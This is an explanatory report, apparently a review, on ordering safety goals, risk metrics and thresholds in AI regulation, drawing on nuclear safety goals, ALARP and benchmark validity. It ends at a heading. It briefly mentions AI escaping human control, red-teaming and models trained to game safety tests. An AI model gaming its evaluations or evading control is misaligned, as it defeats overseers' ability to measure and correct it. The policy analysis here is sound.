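# Goals, Risk Metrics and Numerical Thresholds in AI Safety Regulation: Which to Set First

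## What a safety rule contains and why the order matters

Governments write safety rules to limit the harm that products and activities cause, and they have recently begun writing them for artificial intelligence (AI). A safety rule can contain a safety goal, a risk metric and a threshold. The safety goal states which harm the rule should prevent, to whom, and to what extent. The risk metric is the quantity measured to judge whether a product meets the goal. The threshold is the value of that quantity that triggers a consequence, such as a ban on sale.

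An invented rule makes the parts visible. Imagine a phone app in which an AI system reads a person's description of their symptoms and recommends what to do next, and a regulator who writes:

> Patients who use an AI symptom checker must face no greater risk of death or lasting injury from delayed treatment than callers to the national nurse helpline. A company may sell such an app only if the app recommends staying at home in no more than 1 in 1,000 cases when tested on the regulator's set of 20,000 past emergencies.

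The opening sentence is the goal. It states the harm (death or lasting injury through delay), the people (patients who use the app) and the extent (no worse than the nurses). The metric is the share of emergency cases in which the app recommends staying at home. The set of 20,000 past cases is part of the metric, because a different set would give a different result. The threshold is 1 in 1,000, so an app can make at most 20 such errors in the test and still go on sale.

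The rule's wording doesn't prove that an app with 20 errors is as safe as the nurses. Somebody has to work out how the error count relates to the nurses' level of safety, and the order in which the regulator sets the three parts affects whether and when this happens.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Many product safety standards take their basic vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how many people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and how likely they are to avoid or limit the damage.

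Some made-up figures for the symptom checker show how these fit together. Suppose people consult the app a million times a year, and 20,000 of those consultations concern an emergency. At the permitted error rate, the app recommends staying at home in 20 of them. Ten of those patients distrust the advice and go to hospital anyway. Of the ten who stay at home, one dies or suffers lasting injury. The risk is therefore one death or lasting injury per million consultations. The metric in the invented rule covers only the middle of this chain, the 20 errors in 20,000 emergencies. It is a proxy, a quantity the regulator measures instead of the harm because it is easier to measure.

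AI developers face the same gap on a larger scale. They mostly measure what their models can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that these capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate and do not themselves give the probability or amount of harm.

Whether one serious injury per million consultations is too many is a value judgement that even a perfect estimate of the app's risk cannot settle. Under Guide 51, a product is safe when its risk is tolerable, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society".

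### Who writes the parts

The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* uses "regulator" for the government entity that creates a binding command, checks compliance and imposes the consequences. This is usually an agency, but it can also be a legislature or a court. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A technical standard is a specification that a standards body draws up, and companies may normally ignore it unless a law or a contract gives it force. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that under European product law, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to have complied with the statute.

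Different bodies can write the three parts of a rule in separate documents. A legislature may write the goal, a standards committee the metric, and a company or an agency the threshold. The order in which the parts are set therefore also determines which body decides first.

The symptom checker is an easy case because it does one job. A general-purpose AI model learns patterns from large amounts of data and can use them for many different tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions. No set of 20,000 test cases could represent everything people do with it. The most capable systems of this kind are commonly called "frontier AI".

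### The usual sequence, and for whom it was written

Risk managers already have a standard order of work, best known from ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018). An organisation first defines the scope of the exercise and its objectives. It then sets risk criteria, which include the amount and type of risk it is willing to take. Next it identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how serious they are, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats the ones that need it. The maker of the symptom checker would decide what the app is for and how many errors it will accept, list the ways the app might mislead a patient, estimate how often each happens, compare those estimates with the limit, and fix whatever exceeds it.

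Objectives clearly come early in this sequence. The order of metric and threshold is less clear because ISO puts both into the step of setting criteria, where the organisation decides how to define and measure likelihood and consequences and how much risk it may take. ISO also describes the process as iterative in practice and the criteria as "dynamic", and the evaluation may lead the organisation to reconsider its objectives.

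Guide 51 has a similar loop for safety. The assessor identifies the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risk from each, and reduces any intolerable risk to a tolerable level. ISO/IEC list the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable among the factors that can determine that level, and they want drafters to review it as technology improves. People find out what is achievable partly by building and measuring.

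A regulator cannot adopt either list unchanged. ISO 31000 is a guide for an organisation managing the risks it faces itself, and it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on that organisation's objectives, including good effects. It allows the organisation to take more risk in pursuit of an opportunity. That may be sensible for a company risking its own money, but here the patients bear the injury. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre finds that managing risks to an organisation's objectives differs fundamentally from addressing the risks AI systems pose to individuals, and holds that standards under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, must address the risks to individuals. Touzet and colleagues prefer Guide 51 to ISO 31000 for much the same reason.

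Guide 51 is closer to a regulator's position, since people who draft standards also write for others. ISO/IEC consider it critical for drafters to determine whether the drafting committee or the manufacturer using the standard performs the risk assessment. *Risk Management in Regulatory Frameworks*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is among the attempts to apply the whole process to government. Even if the steps carry over well, iterating is harder for a regulator than for a company. A company can change its criteria at the next board meeting, but a regulator usually has to go through a legal procedure again to change a number, and by then companies have designed products around the old one.

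### Three kinds of rule

Not every rule needs all three parts. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which the regulator intervenes. A prescriptive rule (they call it technology-based) governs the company's actions by fixing a design or a procedure. A performance-based rule governs the result. A management-based rule governs planning by requiring the company to analyse and control its own risks. The table applies this distinction to the symptom checker.

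| Kind of rule | Example | What the regulator has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The app must display the emergency number on every screen. | A goal, and good reason to think the feature serves it. The rule needs no risk metric and no threshold. |
| Performance-based | The app may recommend staying at home in at most 1 in 1,000 emergency cases. | A goal, a metric and a threshold. |
| Management-based | The company must list the ways the app could injure patients, set limits for each, monitor them and correct failures. | A goal, and criteria for an adequate plan. The company chooses the metrics and thresholds. |

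The order matters most for performance-based rules, because all three parts have to fit together. ISO/IEC advise drafters to express requirements in terms of performance where they can. Their example fully defines the metric, the stopping distance of a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h, but leaves the number blank as "x metres".

US meat and poultry regulation provides an example of a management-based rule. Inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require processors to identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point and correct any breach. According to Coglianese and Lazer, regulators offered examples but let firms choose the limits. They find that such rules can work well where firms differ widely and the regulator has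 difficulty monitoring results. Both conditions plausibly hold for AI.

The AI Act takes a similar approach to the products it classes as high-risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, its requirements are deliberately open-ended and leave providers to judge the level of risk. A European standard in preparation, *AI Risk Management*, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. The legislature has set the goal of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and left companies to set the threshold.

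A rule can also consist of only a goal. For example, American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. The National Academies count this as regulation too, since the prospect of penalties after an accident gives employers a reason to prevent one.

### Four candidate orders

A regulator who does want all three parts could start with any of them, or could work on them together.

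Starting with the goal means deciding which harm to prevent, then looking for a quantity that tracks it, then setting a threshold for that quantity. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar approach for frontier AI. They suggest that regulators begin mostly with high-level principles, such as requiring systems to be safe and secure, closely oversee how developers apply them, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. They accept that principles give companies less certainty than rules do and cost more to enforce.

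A regulator that sets only a goal risks choosing one that nobody can check. Suppose the regulator of the symptom checker stops at "the app's advice must cause fewer than one death per 100,000 consultations". To be 95 percent confident that an app meets this goal, someone would have to observe about 300,000 consultations without a single such death, and no company has that many before the app goes on sale. After that, someone would have to work out for each death whether earlier treatment would have saved the patient. Even a company trying to comply could not tell whether it had, and an inspector would struggle to prove a violation.

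Starting with the metric means choosing a quantity that people can already measure reliably, collecting results, and only then deciding what to require. Regulators then have data when they set limits, but they may choose a quantity because it is convenient to measure. Suppose the only available test measures overall accuracy, and 200 of every 10,000 consultations concern an emergency. An app that tells everyone to stay at home is right in 9,800 of the 10,000 consultations, or 98 percent, assuming the other patients really can stay at home. It would pass a 95 percent threshold while missing every emergency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns more generally that thresholds are "imperfect proxies" that focus on what can be measured, even where nobody can fully measure the underlying risk.

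A rule that starts with a number can start with an acceptable level of risk or with a threshold that triggers extra obligations. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose the first. An authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies, and engineers would then use statistical tests to put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. Levy and Perl want to keep the value judgement separate from the engineering, and they argue that a test result has a definite meaning only when compared with a publicly stated figure. They find no such figure in any major AI framework. The AI Act has a threshold of the second kind, which places additional obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable. AI companies also set thresholds for dangerous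 capabilities, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes as ad hoc and thinly justified.

An exact number can still be applied to the wrong quantity. If the regulator announces "1 in 1,000" before settling what it is a share of, a company may read it as 1 in 1,000 consultations. That would permit 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 consultations. Since only 200 of those consultations are emergencies, the app could fail 1 in 20 emergency patients and still comply, which is fifty times the rate in the original rule. Levy and Perl guard against part of this problem by having the authority set the range of inputs together with the probability.

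The remaining option is to draft all three parts roughly, try them out and revise them together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that objectives for frontier AI are hard to fix in advance because choosing them is so entangled with what later steps reveal, which may make something like this approach unavoidable. For example, a symptom checker that sends every user to hospital makes no dangerous errors and passes the test perfectly, but it fills emergency wards with people who have colds. Trying out the metric shows the regulator that the goal left out the other patients. But a regulator who is free to revise can also loosen the threshold to fit existing products, and if the best app on the market misses 1 emergency in 100, the easiest revision is to declare that rate tolerable.

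## Safety goals: which harm, to whom, and compared with what

The goal for the symptom checker is that delayed treatment should put its users at no greater risk than callers to the nurse helpline. This leaves several questions open, and the regulator has to answer them before anyone can measure whether an app complies.

### What a goal has to settle

One question is which harms count. The goal covers delay, but not needless hospital visits, wrong medicines or leaked medical records. A company that tries to reduce the harms the goal covers may make the others worse, as with the app that sends everyone to hospital.

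Regulators also have to decide whom the goal protects. Suppose nine in ten users of a medical app face a risk of 0.5 deaths per million consultations, and the remaining tenth, who describe their symptoms in a second language, face 5. The average is 0.95. A limit of one per million for the average user would permit the app, but the same limit for the most exposed group would not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) mentions US oil and gas facilities, which must observe stricter limits for people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A limit on individual risk also does not cap the total number of deaths. At one death per million consultations, ten million consultations cause ten deaths and a billion cause a thousand.

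The period matters because a yearly average can obscure a brief rise in risk. If a faulty update makes the app ten times as dangerous for one week, the average risk for the year rises by only 17 percent. Territory also matters, because a goal that protects only a country's own residents would not cover the harm from an AI model that helps criminals attack hospitals abroad.

The regulator must also decide what kind of causation counts. The app may mislead an honest patient, or it may give bad advice to someone who lied to it. Much of the concern about frontier AI is that people will misuse a model on purpose. Koessler and colleagues note that a limit can refer to the final harm, such as deaths, or to an event that may lead to it, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. The probability of the event is usually easier to estimate, but an acceptable probability is harder to set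 because it depends on how much harm would follow. Some AI statutes answer part of this by defining "catastrophic risk".

Koessler and colleagues identify three value judgements in the remaining question of how much protection to require: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should matter, and what to do when the harms, benefits and costs are all uncertain. Regulators have made these judgements differently.

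### One app under four kinds of goal

Suppose people consult the symptom checker ten million times a year, and ten die because it wrongly told them to stay at home. The same number of calls to the nurse helpline would lead to eight such deaths. The app also sends 30 people to hospital who would otherwise have sought no advice and died.

An absolute ceiling limits risk regardless of the benefits or costs. If the ceiling is one death per million consultations, the app just meets it. Touzet and colleagues sketch such a system for advanced AI, in which developers model the risk and regulators compare the result with a tolerance level set beforehand. A ceiling is easy to state, but it gives a company no reason to make the app safer once the risk is below it.

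ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable", provides that reason. It requires the company to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. A follow-up message to every patient would prevent five of the ten deaths for £15 million a year, or £3 million per death prevented. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the message, but ALARP would probably require it, since £3 million isn't grossly more than £2 million. Having a doctor check every recommendation might prevent the other five deaths, but at £400 million each, so the company could refuse to do that.

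Koessler and colleagues trace ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Many industries now combine it with two thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must show that the risk is ALARP. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find that the British regulator relies less on the numbers than on its judgement of each plant's safety case, in which the operator lists the hazards and justifies its precautions. This lets the standard rise as precautions become cheaper. Critics say ALARP is vague and stifles innovation. A small AI regulator might also struggle to judge, for hundreds of products, whether the cost of a precaution is "grossly disproportionate" to the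 risk it removes.

A goal can also require a new system to be no worse than what exists. European transport regulation calls its version GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires that a new system add no risk compared with the existing state of the art. The symptom checker fails this test, with ten deaths against the helpline's eight.

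Under GAMAB, the regulator does not have to name an acceptable number of deaths, because the standard is the level of risk that people already live with. That level may be high, which is one reason to compare with a good performer instead, such as the "careful and competent" human driver in British law on automated vehicles. The existing level may also be unknown, for example if the helpline never counted the callers who died at home. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a framework for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, notes that the true outcomes are often unavailable, especially for long-standing systems that people consider safe by convention.

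The symptom checker, which saves 30 people and causes ten deaths, fares best when its benefits are weighed against its risks. Google took this approach in its 2018 AI principles, under which it would proceed with applications that carried a material risk of harm "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold, since much depends on how Google applies it. The ten who die are also different people from the 30 who are saved, and a patient who would otherwise have called the helpline gets no benefit from someone else's rescue. Ziosi and colleagues add that, for frontier AI, cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms can't be quantified.

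The same app therefore passes two of these tests, fails one, and passes ALARP only after the company adds the message.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The four forms also differ in whether they cover all the risk or only what the new system adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defines absolute risk as the total risk and marginal risk as the difference from a baseline. The symptom checker's absolute risk is ten deaths a year. If the baseline is the helpline, its marginal risk is two deaths a year. If the patients would otherwise have searched the web, and 25 of them would have died each year, its marginal risk is minus 15.

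AI developers increasingly assess marginal risk, which GovAI considers generally sensible. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure, and assessing it avoids blaming a developer for dangers that existed anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to estimate it. Modellers break an attack into steps and use historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate the probability of each step when nobody uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They then estimate how much risk such models add. The method fits less well when an AI system escapes human control, because there is no baseline without AI.

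A limit on added risk does not cap total risk if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack was 1 in 1,000 a year in 2023, and every developer promises to release no model that adds more than 10 percent to the risk already present. If each new model adds exactly 10 percent, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, and after 25 it is almost eleven times the original, about 1 in 92 a year. Every developer has still kept its promise, and every assessment was correct. If the promise had referred to the risk in 2023, the second model would have broken it, because the two models together raise the risk by 21 percent.

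Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. Ziosi and colleagues compare shifting baselines to boiling a frog, because absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

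Competition can speed this up. According to GovAI, some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The least careful company can then set the baseline for the rest. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to comparing a new frontier model with every available model, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread. It warns of a "slippery slope" and recommends comparing the new model with standard tools such as internet search instead.

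The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes the concept of marginal risk. It describes a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance of starting a pandemic every month, and asks whether the existence of other careless laboratories would excuse it. One commenter replied that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another participant disagreed, giving the example of three developers who are each, independently, 80 percent likely to cause disaster. The arithmetic supports this objection, because the chance that at least one causes disaster is 99.2 percent with all three developers and still 96 percent if one withdraws. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about three percentage points, roughly thirty times smaller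 than the total.

The post goes too far in dismissing marginal risk altogether. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much risk the release would add. But a government that wants to protect the public also needs a limit on total risk, or at least a baseline that the regulated companies cannot move. US nuclear regulators eventually chose such a baseline.

### How the United States set its nuclear safety goals

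The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left the Atomic Energy Commission to define the term. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation in the 1970s, describes what followed. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that safety depended on recognising all possible accidents, making them acceptably unlikely, and protecting the public if one happened anyway. Nobody could yet calculate the probabilities, so engineers assumed pessimistic accidents and designed several independent layers of protection against them. Regulators judged these plants safe without saying how much risk remained.

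Numerical safety limits for reactors appeared before there was a reliable way to check them. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limits on how often a reactor might release various amounts of radioactive iodine. In 1973 the US regulator's staff suggested that a serious accident, defined by the radiation dose to people nearby, should happen less than once in a million years of operating a reactor. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, proposed the same figure but defined a serious accident as one as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

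The *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), published in October 1975, was the first quantitative assessment of accident risk for the common type of US reactor. It provided the missing method for tracing a sequence of failures, estimating the probability of each, and calculating how often an accident would follow and how many people it would harm.

The NRC still had no explicit safety goal when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. The advisory committee recommended quantitative goals in May, and the President's Commission on the accident called on the agency to explain its safety philosophy more clearly. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), a memorandum by the NRC's head of operations, traces the safety goal policy to that commission.

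In 1980 the advisory committee published a trial set of goals that mixed several of the forms above. Each limit on risk had a ceiling and a stricter target below it. Operators would then reduce the risk further as long as this cost at most $1 million for each cancer death avoided, or $5 million for each early death. The committee gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 100 people killed at once would count as about 250. It based its ceiling on cancer deaths on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, roughly a year's output of a large plant, and the committee set the nuclear ceiling at 10 deaths for the same output.

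After two workshops and a 1982 draft, the NRC adopted revised safety goals in 1983 for a two-year trial. It told its staff not to use the goals for licensing during the trial. The staff compared the goals with a few past decisions and found them generally consistent, though the result depended on how they applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The NRC issued the final policy in August 1986.

| | 1983 trial version | 1986 final policy |
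|---|---|---|
| Prompt deaths from accidents | At most 0.1% of the risk from other accidents, for an average person within 1 mile | Unchanged |
| Cancer deaths from plant operation | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, for people within 50 miles | Same percentage, for people within 10 miles |
| Large-scale core melt | Normally below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Omitted |
| Value of avoiding radiation | $1,000 per person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed | Omitted |
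| Large release of radioactive material | No figure | Below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year, proposed for further study |

The change from 50 to 10 miles made the cancer limit stricter. People near the plant receive most of the radiation, so an average over 50 miles includes many residents with hardly any exposure. The limit still doesn't depend on how many people live near the plant. A plant near a city could meet it with the same risk per person as a plant in the desert, but kill many more people in an accident. So the advisory committee called it an individual goal, although the NRC had worded it as one for the population.

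The NRC also left out harms it could not readily measure. It excluded sabotage in 1983 because it saw no basis for estimating the risk. The final policy contained no goal for contaminated land, although the Chernobyl accident had made a large area uninhabitable four months earlier. In a later staff paper, the NRC (1998) acknowledged that such contamination can have a major impact on society. The paper also noted that annual averages can conceal short periods of much higher risk, such as during some work on a shut-down reactor.

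### From words to a limit on core damage

The 1986 policy starts with a qualitative goal that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear power plants. A second goal requires that the risk to society be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and that it not add significantly to other risks.

To make "significant" measurable, the NRC set the limit at 0.1 percent of the risk people already face. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so a reactor may add at most 5 in 10 million a year to the risk of prompt death for an average person living within a mile. This limits marginal risk, but reactors barely affect the baseline, which consists mostly of car crashes, falls and other ordinary accidents. Few people live within a mile of two nuclear sites, whereas one person can be exposed to every AI model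 on the market.

The choice of 0.1 percent was a value judgement. The NRC considered it low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern, and said that a higher percentage wouldn't necessarily be significant. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, had proposed an individual limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, twenty times the NRC's figure for prompt deaths, although the two limits don't cover exactly the same deaths.

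An engineer cannot observe a risk of 5 in 10 million, so the NRC needed a quantity closer to the machinery. Core damage means that the reactor's fuel loses its cooling and may melt. If this happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment building fails to hold the radioactive material in one case out of ten, a release occurs once in 100,000 reactor-years. The limit for prompt deaths then holds as long as an average person within a mile has at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying from the release:

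1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 5 in 10 million per year

The wind may blow the material elsewhere, and many residents will have time to leave. In 1993 the advisory committee judged that the limits on core damage and containment failure together were an adequate substitute for the health objectives.

The 1 in 10,000 figure did not come from this calculation. The advisory committee had already proposed it as a goal for core melt in 1980, and it appeared in the drafts of 1982 and 1983. The NRC dropped it in 1986 and brought it back in 1990 as a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging its rules on accident prevention. According to the NRC history, the 1990 decision expressly stated that such subsidiary figures were not to become requirements, because the risk estimates were still too uncertain. This contradicts Behrens and Özcan, who say that US operators are required to demonstrate that they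 meet the figure.

The goal changed how the numbers related to each other. The staff arranged them in four levels, with the goals in words at the top, followed by the health objectives, the frequency of a large release, and the frequency of core damage. Each level had to be consistent with the one above it and not accidentally become a stricter policy. The limit on large releases did not meet this requirement. The staff tried for years to define "large", but concluded in 1993 that with a limit of one in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC gave up the attempt. Nobody would have had a reason to call the limit too strict without the health objectives to compare it with.

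The nuclear case supports starting with a goal in words, since "adequate protection" came first, but the measurable version came more than thirty years later. Nobody could have checked a measurable goal before 1975, when the method for doing so became available. Having the method wasn't enough, because the NRC began to set goals only four years later, after an accident. Behrens and Özcan find that several high-risk industries introduced thresholds late, often after an accident. For example, the United States adopted safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed.

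Reactor designers reached the safety level the NRC eventually chose without needing a numerical target. In 1990, after reviewing risk assessments for a sample of plants, the agency found that the plants did better than its health objectives required. It could not rule out that its design rules had been stricter than necessary.

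## Risk metrics: what can be measured and how well it stands for harm

The NRC could use core damage as a proxy for deaths because engineers could estimate how often core damage would lead to a radioactive release, and how often a release would kill someone. AI regulators can choose from many quantities, including test scores, incident reports and the computation used to train a model, but they know much less about how any of these relates to harm.

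### What a complete definition contains

The name "error rate" leaves most of the metric's definition open. A full definition specifies the quantity, its unit, the population it covers, the period, the method of measurement and the treatment of uncertainty. For the symptom checker, the quantity is wrong advice to stay at home, and the unit is errors per 1,000 emergencies. The population is everyone who consults the app in an emergency, represented by the regulator's 20,000 past cases. The period might run until the next update, when the company has to repeat the test.

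Details of the method can change the result a lot. For example, the regulator has to decide whether advice to see a doctor tomorrow counts as advice to stay at home. Many AI systems also give different answers to a repeated question, so the regulator has to decide how to score a case that the app gets right nine times out of ten.

Uncertainty matters because the test covers only a sample of emergencies. An app with a true error rate of 1.3 per 1,000, which is 30 percent over the limit, would make 20 errors or fewer in about one test out of seven. If the regulator wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is within the limit, it can allow only 12 errors. Both versions of the rule have a threshold of 1 in 1,000, but the second is much harder to pass.

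The unit in which failures are counted also takes some thought. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a reactor's emergency shutdown system does nothing until something else goes wrong, so it makes sense to measure how often it fails when called upon. For flight-control software, they suggest counting failures per flight instead of per hour, because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. The choice of unit also matters for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. If a new agent works twice as fast as its predecessor and makes the same number of mistakes per task, its mistakes per hour double.

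### Choosing among candidate metrics

Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, name five properties of a good measure, which Franco and Montibeller (2011) explain in a guide to structuring decisions. A measure should be unambiguous, with a clear relationship between consequences and their descriptions. It should be comprehensive, covering the full range of possible consequences, and direct, describing them as closely as possible. It should be operational, meaning people can get the information in practice and use it to weigh one objective against another. Decision-makers should also be able to understand it and explain it to others.

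No candidate for AI has all five. In the table, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In a human uplift test, researchers give an AI model to some participants but not to others, and compare how well the two groups perform a task.

| Candidate metric | Where it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or financial losses per year | Direct and easy to understand | Not operational before release, or for disasters that are rare. Covers only the harms that someone counts. |
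| Success in human uplift tests | Fairly direct for misuse, since it shows what people can do with the model | Slow and expensive. Volunteers and harmless substitute tasks take the place of criminals and real attacks. |
| Benchmark scores | Operational, because tests are cheap and easy to repeat | Indirect and ambiguous. Ten more points may mean much more harm or none. |
| Incident rates | Fairly direct, since they come from real use | Depend on who reports, and on knowing how many people use the system. Available only after harm or a near miss. |
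| Training compute | Operational, since the developer can estimate it before training begins | The least direct of the five, and hard for the public to interpret |

Training compute is precise but ambiguous in Keeney and Gregory's sense, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in the harm they cause. Incident rates can also mislead. If a company adds a button to its app for reporting bad advice, reports could rise from 10 to 40 per million consultations without the app becoming four times as dangerous.

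Franco and Montibeller advise using a direct measure where one exists. Otherwise, they suggest splitting the objective into parts that can be measured directly. For the symptom checker, a regulator could separately measure how often the app gives wrong advice, how often patients follow it, and how often the resulting delay injures them. Proxies are the fallback, and many fields rely on them. Some medical trials, for example, measure blood pressure instead of heart attacks.

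### From compute to harm

Suppose a regulator wants to limit losses from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The regulator could intervene at several points between the training of an AI model and the loss.

Training compute is the earliest metric available, because a developer can estimate it before buying any computing time. For the most common design of language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. But this estimate doesn't show whether the model can break into a computer. Better data and training methods also let developers get more capable models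 from the same amount of compute.

A hacking benchmark is a closer proxy for harm. Still, as Touzet and colleagues point out, one benchmark score probably reflects several capabilities, and capability tests often leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how an attack leads to harm. If a model's score doubles, losses may hardly change, because criminals may already have access to more companies than they have time to extort. But losses could rise steeply if the difficulty of breaking in was what had limited criminals.

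An uplift test could measure how much faster beginners break into a practice network with a model's help, but not how many people will try to break into a real one. Losses from real attacks reflect every factor that contributes to the harm, but they become known only after the attacks, and investigators may be unable to tell whether the attackers used AI.

Every step towards the harm makes the metric more relevant but also makes it depend on something that a developer can't observe in the laboratory. A regulator who starts from what can already be measured will therefore tend to choose a metric near the compute end of the chain.

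### Where AI evaluations lose validity

Measurement theory distinguishes between a concept, a precise definition of it, an instrument for measuring it and the resulting score. A measurement is valid if the score reflects the concept, and reliable if different people using the instrument get consistent results.

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applied these ideas to the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework of the AI company Anthropic. The concept was catastrophic risk, and the policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The instruments were dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. The score was an "AI Safety Level".

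Kasirzadeh finds problems at each stage. The definition leaves out the danger from combining models that are harmless separately, as well as indirect effects such as an arms race between states. Red-teamers may have less skill or imagination than real attackers, and people may use the released model in ways that no tester tried. The levels only rank models. The step from level 2 to level 3 need not add as much risk as the step from 3 to 4, so a regulator who adopted the levels as a metric could not add up or average the models' risks.

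Safety benchmarks in general have similar weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81 percent) test only for known risks, using prompts written in advance. Another 33 search for new variants of risks that people already anticipate, and only two look for wholly unforeseen behaviour. A high score therefore mostly shows that a model resists the attacks its testers thought of. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks state which risks they cover.

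The scoring also loses information about severity. In 79 percent of the benchmarks, the sole or main result is the proportion of answers that pass. On these benchmarks, a symptom checker that misses ten heart attacks gets the same pass rate as one that misses ten broken wrists. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

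Yu and colleagues also object to calling these proportions probabilities of harm, since test prompts don't occur in the same proportions as real ones. (They make a similar point about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.) They propose a correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

The formula was tested on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. On one benchmark, the model refused 97.8 percent of prompts about self-harm and 95.1 percent of prompts involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate or toxicity. Combining these figures, the formula estimates that out of every 100,000 queries, the model fails to refuse about 1 concerning self-harm and about 7 concerning hate or toxicity. On the benchmark alone,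 the hate and toxicity problem looks roughly twice as large as the self-harm problem, but it is about six times as large once the frequency of each kind of query is included.

The correction improves the estimate of how often users receive such answers, but it assumes that the model refuses real queries as often as test prompts. It also doesn't account for severity. One answer that encourages a suicide may do more harm than many insults. The score can become a worse measure of harm once developers train their models to do well on the test, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

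### How much testing can prove

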